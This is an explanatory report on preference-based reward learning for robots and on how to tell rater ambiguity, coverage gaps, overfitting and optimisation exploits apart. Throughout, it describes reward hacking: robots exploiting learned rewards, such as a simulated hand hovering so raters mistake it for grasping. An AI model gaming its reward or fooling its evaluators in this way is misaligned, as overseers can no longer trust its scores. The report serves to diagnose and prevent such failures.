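# Why a Robot Trained on Human Comparisons Fails: Telling Apart Rater Ambiguity, Coverage Gaps, Overfitting and Optimisation Exploits

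## How does a robot learn from comparisons, and what are the four suspected causes of failure?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A program called the policy chooses the robot's actions, a reward function scores the results, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to raise the score. Tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no ready-made score, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which went better. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such comparisons to learn a score. A rater (a person, a simulated teacher or another AI model) compares pairs of robot behaviours, and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The optimiser then adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, and the result is called a preference-trained policy.

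Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. With about 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on each task's true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had less success training a simulated arm to feed a patient with a spoon. Their reward model ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly but gave its highest scores for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The arm succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for an arm trained on the true reward.

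A failure like that could have several causes. The raters may have disagreed, or been unable to tell which behaviour was better. The comparisons may have included hardly any examples of spoons behind heads. The reward model may have fitted chance patterns in its sample, or the optimiser may have found a behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. More than one of these causes can be present at once, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each training step does.

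### From two clips to a score

Engineers first let a policy act and record the results. Christiano and colleagues began with an untrained policy, which moves more or less at random, and cut the recordings into clips of one to two seconds. The rater saw two clips side by side and could prefer either one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. They discarded pairs that the rater declined to compare, which is reasonable but also erases the record of where raters struggled.

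The next step turns these votes into numbers. The reward model, usually a neural network, gives each moment of a clip a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ the robot's action. Adding these up gives the clip a total, $R$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, then converts two totals into the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B:

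$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which *PrefMoE* (2026) still writes in essentially the 2017 form:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y = 1$ if the rater preferred A, $y = 0$ if the rater preferred B, and $y = 0.5$ for a tie.

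Suppose clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1. The predicted probability of preferring A is then $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. If the rater preferred A, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater preferred B, the loss is about 1.31, and training pulls the two totals together or reverses them.

Totals of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can only determine differences in reward, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that the rater answers with some randomness, as *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, points out. When the totals differ by 1, this rater picks the worse clip 27% of the time.

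If the data contain one vote for A over B and nothing to contradict it, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from about 0.31 at a gap of 1 to under 0.01 at a gap of 5. A flexible network will therefore keep widening the gap. Christiano and colleagues limited this in two ways. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability at a gap of 1 from 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They also held back some of the comparisons and tuned the regularisation, a penalty on extreme network weights, so that the loss on the held-back pairs stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

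### Training the policy, and holding it back

The optimiser now treats the reward model's output as if it were the real reward. In the 2017 design, acting, comparing and fitting ran at the same time, so raters kept receiving new clips from the improving policy. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes the same kind of loop for a simulated robot arm, with the reward model and the policy taking turns to update. The alternative is to collect all the comparisons at the start and then keep the reward model fixed. When Christiano and colleagues tried that, the results could be bizarre. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys.

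Many systems add a brake here too. If training starts from a policy that already behaves sensibly, the optimiser can maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: it averages, over the new policy's own choices, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies each behaviour's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\tau}$ and rescales.

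A calculation from that formula shows the penalty's effect. Suppose a starting policy does something sound 99 times in 100 and something flawed once, and a reward model wrongly scores the flawed behaviour 3 points higher. The flawed behaviour rises to about 3% of attempts with $\tau = 3$, 17% with $\tau = 1$ and 80% with $\tau = 0.5$. The penalty therefore limits how much the flawed behaviour spreads, but it doesn't correct the reward model's error. It would limit a rare but excellent behaviour just as much.

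The evidence on how well this works is mixed at best. In *Sail into the Headwind*, a mostly theoretical paper aimed at language models, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved that optimisation can settle on bad choices even when the divergence from the starting policy stays small. Tien and colleagues added a related penalty, a KL term in the training objective, to discourage their simulated robots from behaviour unlike that in the reward model's training data. Performance got worse because the penalty relied on its own learned component, which the optimiser also exploited.

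The last step is to find out what the robot did. A rising learned reward is not evidence of success, because the optimiser was working to raise that number. The true outcome has to be measured separately, such as from the simulator's record of where the food ended up or by a person carefully inspecting the scene. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the same kind of human approval both trains the reward model and grades the finished policy, the training errors and the grading errors will tend to coincide.

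### Where the comparisons come from now

In the basic setting of *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), human annotators still choose between moments or segments from two different recordings. For experiments, researchers often replace them with a simulated teacher, a program that chooses using the task's true reward, with or without deliberate mistakes. This provides thousands of comparisons without human labelling, and the researchers know exactly how wrong the choices are. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* instead uses a vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text together, as the rater.

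A newer source does without anyone judging the pair. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, sort the supervision behind current robot reward models into human annotation, human-guided automation and full automation, and Robometer is a good example of how far the automation goes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, assembled over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body, along with videos of people, and built their pairs from these by rule:

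- Two recordings of the same instruction, where one is an expert demonstration and the other a failure, or where one got further. The better one wins.
- Two recordings of different instructions. The one that matches the stated instruction wins, and the other counts as zero progress however skilfully the robot moved.
- One expert recording and a doctored copy that runs partly or wholly backwards. The forward version wins.

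The rules are easy to apply and mostly sensible, but there might be exceptions. A wiping motion looks much the same in reverse, so the rule would label one clip as clearly better when the two are nearly equal. This is a guess based on how the rule works, and Liang and colleagues do not report such a case.

Training then minimises the sum of three losses. The preference loss trains the network to predict which of the two videos better fulfils the instruction. The progress loss trains it to estimate how far along the task is at each frame, from 0 to 1, with the halfway frame of an expert demonstration counting as 0.5. The success loss trains it to predict whether the task is complete at each frame. Most failed recordings have no progress labels, so training uses them through the comparisons. Liang and colleagues measured how well Robometer's scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts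 in recordings from unfamiliar scenes, using Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct order and 0 is chance. Tau was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 when they added the preference loss, and 0.64 when they added failed recordings too.

Robometer departs from the Bradley–Terry recipe because its preference loss trains a separate classifier that takes both videos as input, while the policy learns from the progress and success outputs. The comparisons affect the reward only through the network that all these outputs share. Robometer could therefore rank a pair correctly and still give the worse video the higher progress score, so adding comparisons changes the reward less directly than it would in a Bradley–Terry model.

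On a physical arm, training with it as the reward raised a pretrained policy's success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. But a policy can also exploit it. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against it on a drawer task produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training against the true reward.

### Four places where the fault can enter

Rater ambiguity arises during comparison, when the votes fail to establish a single ordering because the two clips are close, raters apply different criteria, or the clips don't show what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a case of the last kind. A simulated robotic hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, where raters could not tell hovering from grasping. They also show how honest votes can mislead. Suppose behaviour A is always worth 1, while behaviour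 B is worth 10, but raters notice B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise see none. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B's apparent value averages 4 to A's 1.

A coverage gap enters earlier, when engineers collect behaviours and choose which pairs to show. Some gap is unavoidable, because even 1,000 clips make 499,500 possible pairs. It becomes a cause of failure when a kind of behaviour is so rare in the comparisons that the data do not determine its score. For the feeding robot, nearly every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. Over that range, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position rank attempts the same way, so both fit the comparisons. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the two measures rank attempts differently behind the head, where there was almost nothing to compare.

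Overfitting can occur when engineers fit the reward model. The network learns chance patterns in its training pairs, so it is less accurate on new pairs from the same source. A coverage gap instead causes errors in situations that the source doesn't include. Tien and colleagues trained another simulated arm to reach for a target. Its reward model scored 95.4% on its training pairs and 96.6% on unseen ones, so by this definition it had not overfitted. Yet the policy trained on that reward model reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward.

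An optimisation exploit arises when the optimiser trains the policy. A behaviour becomes more frequent because the reward model overrates it. The reaching arm, for example, learned to fold up and spin very fast. Its reward model had correctly given folded arms lower scores in the test pairs, but it had also learned a weak association between speed and success. No clip in the training data showed speeds close to those the arm eventually reached.

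The four causes can act together. An optimisation exploit requires an error in the reward model, defined here as the learned score minus the true value. An optimiser that searches for high scores will drift towards behaviours where this error is large and positive, and the error can come from any of the other three causes or a mixture of them. In one set of experiments, Tien and colleagues altered only the simulated rater, for instance by flipping 10% of the votes or by having the rater skip pairs in which both attempts were poor. Accuracy on test pairs stayed high while the policies got much worse. The rater's habit of skipping poor pairs opened a coverage gap by removing bad behaviour from the data, and the optimiser then found its way to bad behaviour.

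Rashidinejad and Tian show the whole chain in a toy problem with three options. A good option appears often in the comparisons and a poor one appears once. At a reward gap of 1, the worse option wins 27% of the time. If the poor option wins its only comparison, several standard methods that train a policy directly on comparisons fit that single vote and make the policy choose the poor option more often. In their construction, this lowers the reward by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%, however large the dataset is. The noisy vote, the thin coverage, the fitting and the optimisation all contribute, and removing any one of them could prevent the failure. Asking for nine independent votes on that pair, for example, would cut the chance of a wrong majority from 27% to about 7%.

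### Other ways of dividing the problem

Earlier work classifies these failures differently. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, divides them into misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation. Its "misgeneralisation" covers both coverage gaps and overfitting, which this report separates because they need different remedies. Casper and colleagues group problems by pipeline stage, covering human feedback, the reward model and the policy, with a separate category for training the last two together. They also ask whether better practice could fix each problem or whether it is inherent in the method. Liu and colleagues treat differences among raters, the choice of comparisons, statistical uncertainty and reward hacking (their term for what an exploit does) as linked questions about estimation.

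The 2023 workshop grouping has one advantage over the four causes because it includes misspecification, in which the reward model cannot represent what the rater cares about. Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from a feeding robot's reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but dropped the food on the floor. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so the missing input hurt only the reward model. Two clips that look identical to such a model can receive opposite votes, which would be easy to mistake for ambiguous rating.

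### What a wrong attribution costs

Each cause has its own repair. For rater ambiguity, engineers can show the same pairs to more raters, or ask again with a better camera angle or clearer criteria. This is usually the cheap option, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage of the time. To fill a coverage gap, the robot must produce new behaviours, which on a physical robot means machine time, wear and a person to reset the scene. To reduce overfitting, engineers can regularise and refit the reward model without new data, but they must then retrain the policy to learn whether it helped. To counter an exploit, they can strengthen the KL penalty, stop training sooner or collect comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour, though the first two may also sacrifice some genuine improvement.

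Most of these fixes achieve little when applied to the wrong cause. More votes on the feeding robot's existing clips would presumably have confirmed that spilling food is bad, which its reward model had already learned, and added no data about the region behind the head. This is a prediction from the mechanism. Researchers have studied the causes one or two at a time, and there seems to be no published experiment that tests a single failed robot for all four.

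Tien and colleagues trained a third robot to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They gave its reward model more comparisons, then a larger network, then cleaner inputs, all with error-free votes, but the robot still could not scratch. Its performance improved sharply only when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just taken place.

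## Is the learned reward at fault at all?

The itch-scratching robot succeeded 1.3% of the time. Tien and colleagues could attribute this to its reward model because the same simulated arm succeeded 97% of the time when they trained it on the true reward. Without that comparison, the low success rate might have meant that the arm could not make the movement, that the optimiser needed more training, or that the robot never scratched the itch by chance and so had no success to learn from. A policy trained on a correct reward can also do well in its training scenes and then fail in new ones.

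New comparisons fix none of these problems, so it makes sense to rule them out before looking for any of the four causes.

### The ground-truth control

A ground-truth control repeats the failed training run but uses the true outcome as the reward. If the control succeeds, the robot can do the task and the optimiser can learn it within the budget, so the learned reward is probably at fault. If the control fails too, the reward model might still be bad, but the robot's failure is no longer evidence of it.

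The comparison only works if everything except the reward stays the same: the starting policy, the optimiser and its settings, the amount of training, what the policy can observe, and the training scenes. *CriticHack* is a good example. In its main drawer study, the researchers ran five training seeds with the learned reward and five with the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened. Every run started from the same policy and lasted 5,040 episodes, and they tested all the finished policies on the same 512 evaluation seeds.

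Small differences in the optimiser can affect results. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) generated 160 control problems whose best possible score is known in advance, and split them between two training programs. The programs differed only in the rule for updating the network's weights (Adam in one, RAdam in the other), yet the variance of their results differed by a factor of about 2.6. If a control uses a slightly different optimiser, a change in results could therefore come from either the reward or the optimiser.

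One run of each kind isn't enough either. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, trained agents to cross a small grid with lava in it, using rewards learned from comparisons. Over five training seeds, the standard method's average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. The reward model learned the real goal in some runs and a misleading correlate in others, so a single run could have led to either conclusion about whether the reward was at fault.

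The true outcome is often known only at the end of an episode, while a learned reward may score every moment, so a control trained on the true outcome can learn more slowly. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a physical robot reached the target performance in about 15 minutes with a learned reward that tracks progress, and in about 45 minutes with only an end-of-task signal. These were single runs, but stopping both after half an hour would have made the task look too hard for the optimiser. A control that fails should therefore get more time, or a true reward that gives credit for partial progress. *CriticHack* used one of these in its second drawer study.

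If the control still fails, a person can try to do the task by driving the robot remotely. Success would show that the arm and gripper are capable of the task, though the person may see things that the policy's cameras don't capture.

### The cross-scoring test

A successful control also provides a known good policy, which allows another test that requires no further training. Engineers run the failed policy and the good policy from the same starting scenes and score all the recordings with both the learned reward and the true outcome.

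If the failed policy has a higher average learned reward than the good policy, the reward model ranks the two incorrectly, and the optimiser worked correctly by finding a behaviour that scores well. If the good policy scores higher, training failed to reach a better-scoring policy that existed.

| Higher learned score | Better true outcome | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed policy | Good policy | The reward model ranks the two wrongly | Look for the four causes |
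| Good policy | Good policy | The reward model ranks the two correctly, but training missed the better policy | Check optimisation, exploration and behaviour in new scenes |
| Failed policy | Failed policy | The "good" policy is a poor reference, or the outcome measure misses what went wrong | Find a better reference, or check that the task is possible |
| Good policy | Failed policy | The reward model ranks the two wrongly, and training also fell short of the highest learned score | Repair the reward before training any longer |

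Tien and colleagues' experiments produced only the results in the top two rows; the other two follow from the logic of the test. The bottom row is easy to misread, because the robot is doing better than its reward model would predict, and further training could make it worse.

If all the compared clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step changes none of the preferences predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the data cannot determine that constant. But the constant adds 5 points to the score of a policy that finishes in 50 steps and 20 points to the score of one that takes 200. The slower policy could therefore win the cross-scoring test just because it is slower. Engineers can avoid this by scoring episodes of equal length.

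Averages can also hide an error. In *CriticHack*'s second drawer study, training on Robometer raised Robometer's own average score by 0.061, and training on the true reward raised it by 0.056. Yet the Robometer-trained policies succeeded 4.9 percentage points less often and opened the wrong drawer 5.3 points more often. Nearly equal scores like these should count against the reward model, because they don't steer the optimiser towards the better policy. Breaking the scores down by outcome helps expose the error. Before training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer episodes an average of 0.70 and successes 0.63.

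### Three robots with the wrong reward

Tien and colleagues' main experiment, from 2022, illustrates the test. They took an expert policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20%. This gave 324 recordings of varying quality. They compared every pair, using the true reward to choose the winner, which produced 52,326 comparisons. Because these comparisons contain no errors, they amount to a single ranking of the 324 recordings.

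They then checked each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings, and trained policies on the learned and true rewards for a million steps each. The results are averages over three training seeds, with the preference-trained policy first and the control second:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
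| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the failed policy scored higher than the control on the learned reward, so a weak optimiser cannot explain the failures. The same was true with 780 and 7,140 comparisons, and in a fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft, making twelve combinations of task and dataset size in total.

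Three spoon positions illustrate the feeding robot's signed-distance error. Let $d$ be the distance from the spoon to the mouth, counted as negative once the spoon is behind the head. When the spoon is 20 cm in front, $d$ and $|d|$ are both 20, and at the mouth both are 0. When it is 20 cm behind, $|d|$ is 20 again but $d$ is −20. The learned reward rises as $d$ falls, so it is highest for the position behind the head.

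Tien and colleagues confirmed this with a saliency map, which shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. The effect of the spoon's position on the reward should reverse at the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant. The itch-scratching robot's reward model had a similar problem with signed distance, and it also gave too much credit for moving two of the arm's joints. The robot learned to turn the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

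In Reacher, the true reward depends only on distance to the target and joint effort, so the reward model's weak association between speed and success acted as an undeserved bonus for speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the bonus is 0.01 per unit of speed and that speeds in the recordings reach 5. The bonus then adds at most 0.05 per moment, which would rarely change which clip wins. At a speed of 100, it adds 1 point per moment, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

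This suggests removing speed from the reward model's inputs, and Tien and colleagues tried it. Of the 13 numbers the Reacher reward model received, only five affect the true reward, and they called the other eight distractors. Removing all eight improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. The Feeding task did not benefit, because the input its reward model misused, the spoon's position, does matter. The repair also requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant, and a reward model that works from camera images has no list of separate inputs to edit.

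Test accuracy probably can't replace the cross-scoring test. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate reward models led to better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. But its models ranged from an untrained one to fully trained ones, and Tien and colleagues found poor policies even from some reward models with over 99% accuracy. The two results are compatible if low accuracy predicts poor policies but high accuracy doesn't rule them out.

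### When the reward model ranks the good policy higher

Tien and colleagues found the opposite in one case, HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 52,326 comparisons, the control scored 816 under the learned reward and the preference-trained policy scored 191. The preference-trained policy succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the control. They attributed its poor performance to a failure in reinforcement learning and expected better tuning and more training to fix it, which is reasonable but remains a prediction.

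The case is a little puzzling, because the control shows that the robot could learn the task from the true reward. Apparently, a learned reward can rank two finished policies correctly and still be a poor guide for training the robot from one to the other. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, call failures of this kind signal-limited, meaning that the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. They trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, where the only reward came from AI models that watch video, and compared each model's perceived progress with the true outcome. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5, perceived progress was usually high when the robot failed, so the reward was wrong. With their own model, perceived progress was more often low in failed cases, which means the model usually recognised the failure but gave the robot too little help.

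Their comparison has the advantage of not requiring a good policy, but it requires a score with a fixed scale, such as progress from 0 to 100%. A Bradley–Terry score has no fixed scale.

If the reward signal seems adequate, the remaining possible causes are exploration failure, where the robot never tries anything good, and optimisation failure, where it does but the policy doesn't learn to repeat it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) separates the two by comparing the best 5% of attempts collected during training with the policy's average performance. A large gap suggests an optimisation failure, and a small one suggests an exploration failure. Across a range of video games and simulated robots, the best attempts were typically two to three times better than the policy's average, so optimisation was often the bigger problem.

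The measure can mislead when luck plays a large part. If a robot succeeds in 30% of attempts because some starting positions are easy, its best 5% are all successes, and the gap is 70 percentage points even if the policy has learned everything it could. For a preference-trained policy, it would also help to check the learned scores of the attempts with the best true outcomes. If those scores are low, the reward model may be at fault after all. Berseth's experiments used the environments' own scores, so this last check is inferred from how preference training works.

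Exploration failures are common when reward comes only at the end. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a search puzzle for language models. When the starting model never solved the puzzle, all four methods learned nothing, even though two of them had about five times as long. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, all four worked. Robots can also go without reward early in training. If an untrained policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) found that PPO, a standard optimiser, often failed on simulated robot tasks with simplified, sparse rewards. Early guidance from a pretrained robot model raised success on every task without changing the reward.

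Optimisation can also fail when the reward is not at fault. In *RL Token* (2026), two methods that choose one action at a time failed to learn a real-robot task that lasts hundreds of steps, because the learning signal from the final reward didn't reach the early actions. A method that chooses actions in longer chunks kept the starting policy's high success rate and finished in half as many steps.

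### What to do on a physical robot

A physical robot has no simulator state from which to compute the true reward, but a person can watch each attempt and record whether it succeeded. Lee and colleagues did this with a robot arm on two tasks, and tested each finished policy in 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
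| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training on the person's labels raised the arm's success rate on the monkey task from 5% to 75%, so the arm and the optimiser were evidently capable of the task, and the reward must have contributed to Gemini's 10% result. RoboReward's 50% is harder to judge. It is 25 percentage points below the 75% control, but with only 20 trials each, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The control was also imperfect because the person gave a pass or fail, while the models gave a score from 1 to 5.

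This does not take much work. Each run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge 86 attempts or somewhat more. For some tasks, engineers can write a success rule by hand instead. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) did so for placing a lid on a pot, and found that using an off-the-shelf vision-language model instead of the rule produced a much weaker policy, because the model often reported success when there was none.

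Cross-scoring also works on hardware if the reward model can score recorded video. People label the true outcomes from the same recordings, ideally without knowing which policy produced them. If no good policy exists, a person can drive the robot to produce the good recordings, but human driving may look unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which would make a low score hard to interpret. It also helps to alternate between the policies during testing, as *CriticHack* did with its 40 trials per training run, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper affects all of them.

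### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail in new scenes because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

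The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward when the coin is always on the right, so training did not favour either. The feeding robot's reward model had a similar error, but the coin agent's error was in its policy.

Cross-scoring in the new scenes can show whether the policy or the reward model learned the wrong goal. A correct reward gives the coin agent a low score for running past the coin, and a policy that collects it scores higher. An optimisation failure gives the same result, so engineers should also check the training scenes, where the coin agent does well and a poorly optimised one doesn't. A control policy trained on the ground-truth reward should fail in the new scenes too. If the reward model had learned to value the right-hand end, it would give the failed policy the higher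 score. Chen and colleagues built grid tasks where this could happen, with the goal in its usual place in 90% of training scenes.

More varied scenes would help the coin agent, but more comparisons would not. The agent improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, and that agent could find coins anywhere. Variety isn't always so effective. In a maze, an agent that had learned to head for the top right corner kept doing so until the target's location varied over quite a large area.

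Another approach is to train the policy to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable score in a scene and the policy's own score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise in this way, while one that nearly maximises its average score can. Existing regret-based training methods did better in grid worlds, but they didn't always find such a policy.

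It is hard to predict which wrong goal a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and that goals learned early in training persisted after a later stage rewarded something else. If the same holds for robots, a policy that starts from a pretrained model could keep a goal from that earlier training, as could a ground-truth control that starts from the same model.

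## When are the raters' judgements the cause?

If cross-scoring shows that the reward model scores the failed policy above a good one, engineers can turn to the votes behind those scores. Suppose ten people compare two clips of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, and they split six to four. It is tempting to call this noise, but several things could have happened:

- Some raters pressed the wrong button or stopped paying attention.
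- The two attempts were almost equally good.
- Some raters cared more about speed and others about gentleness.
- The camera angle hid whether the cup was stable.

Votes can also look like noise when the reward model lacks information that the raters had. Suppose every rater saw the cup crack in one clip and voted against that clip, but the reward model receives only the arm's position. Its inputs then cannot explain the votes, even though the raters were careful and unanimous.

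Near-ties, different criteria and poor views all count as rater ambiguity, because the votes don't establish a single ordering. Slips look similar but don't count, because a correct ordering exists and enough votes will recover it. A missing input isn't a rating problem, and asking more people won't help.

### What repeated ratings reveal

A cheap test is to ask again, using both the same raters and new ones. If each rater errs independently with probability $e$, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

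$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

At $e = 0.1$, two raters agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Raters who are each right nine times in ten therefore disagree on almost one pair of clips in five. A majority of five such raters still picks the wrong clip less than 1% of the time.

Random slips weaken a preference but don't reverse it as long as the error rate $e$, the chance that a rater accidentally picks the other clip, is below one half. If a share $p$ of careful raters would choose clip A, the share after slips is $e + (1-2e)p$, so the distance from an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. At $e = 0.1$, a 73:27 preference becomes about 68:32, and the reward gap inferred with the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1 to about 0.78.

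Collecting more votes doesn't resolve a disagreement over criteria. If 60% of raters value speed and 40% value gentleness, a fast, rough clip beats a slow, gentle one by 60:40 however many people vote. Careless raters with a 40% error rate would also split 60:40. Having the same people judge the pair twice distinguishes the two cases, because careless raters repeat their answers only 52% of the time, while raters with firm criteria nearly always do.

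The table gives the results that these mechanisms predict:

| Source of conflict | Rater ambiguity? | Same rater, asked twice | Different raters | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | No | Some changed answers, even on easy pairs | Same rate of disagreement | The better clip wins |
| Near-tie | Yes | Many changed answers, but only on close pairs | Same rate of disagreement | The split stays near even |
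| Different criteria | Yes | Few changed answers | Disagreement where the criteria conflict | The split settles at each camp's share |
| Poor view | Yes | Guesses vary, but a misleading view gives steady answers | The same | An even split or a wrong majority |
| Input missing from the reward model | No | Few changed answers | Little disagreement | The votes stay clear and the model still can't fit them |

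Separating these cases by counting votes alone takes many votes, roughly 200 on one pair to tell a 60:40 split reliably from an even one. Asking 20 people twice takes only 40 ratings. It helps to leave some time between the two ratings, because raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

### How often people agree about robot videos

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people repeat their own judgements. Forty-two people compared clips of a simulated arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw ten of them again along the way. People using an ordinary side-by-side display repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time. A second group did so 89% of the time, using a display that marked moments such as collisions, charted unusual features of each clip and gave feedback on consistency.

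If the errors were independent, the agreement formula would give error rates of about 12% and 6%. These are rough estimates, because the raters could also declare a tie. Every clip in the study showed a successful attempt, so people would presumably be more consistent when one robot succeeds and the other drops the can.

Raters took longer with the better display, averaging 31 minutes compared with 23. Although the display made their judgements more consistent, the two groups' confidence ratings did not differ significantly, at 5.3 and 4.8 out of 7. Asking raters how sure they are may therefore be a poor substitute for having them repeat their judgements.

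All of this concerns people agreeing with themselves. Two different people would probably agree less often, since they can also have different criteria.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

The agreement formula assumes independent errors, but raters who watch the same video can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the camera angle causes every rater to choose wrongly on 10% of pairs, and they all judge the rest correctly. Raters are then right 90% of the time, as they would be with independent errors at $e = 0.1$, but they agree on every pair. High agreement can therefore mean either that the raters are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

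The simulated hand from 2017, which only appeared to grasp its object, had this second problem. Adding raters who saw the same camera view would have reinforced the mistake. The natural remedy is to have people rate the same attempts from an angle that shows the gap between the hand and the object. In a simulator, engineers can replay the saved states and film them from any angle, but with a physical robot, they can do this only if a second camera recorded the attempts.

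The camera angle people prefer may not be the most informative. All 12 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed before their main study preferred the front view, but the researchers chose a different view to show collisions. One interviewee had missed a small collision between the can and the table. The video didn't show contact force, which people said they would consider if they had the information.

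A vote that changes with the camera angle is only weak evidence by itself. People using the ordinary display changed 21% of their answers even when the view stayed the same, so engineers should also repeat some pairs from the original angle and check whether the new angle changes a larger share of answers.

### Pairs too close to call

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots turning a dial, using a hammer or walking. People were more willing to choose, and more likely to choose correctly, when the two clips differed more in true reward.

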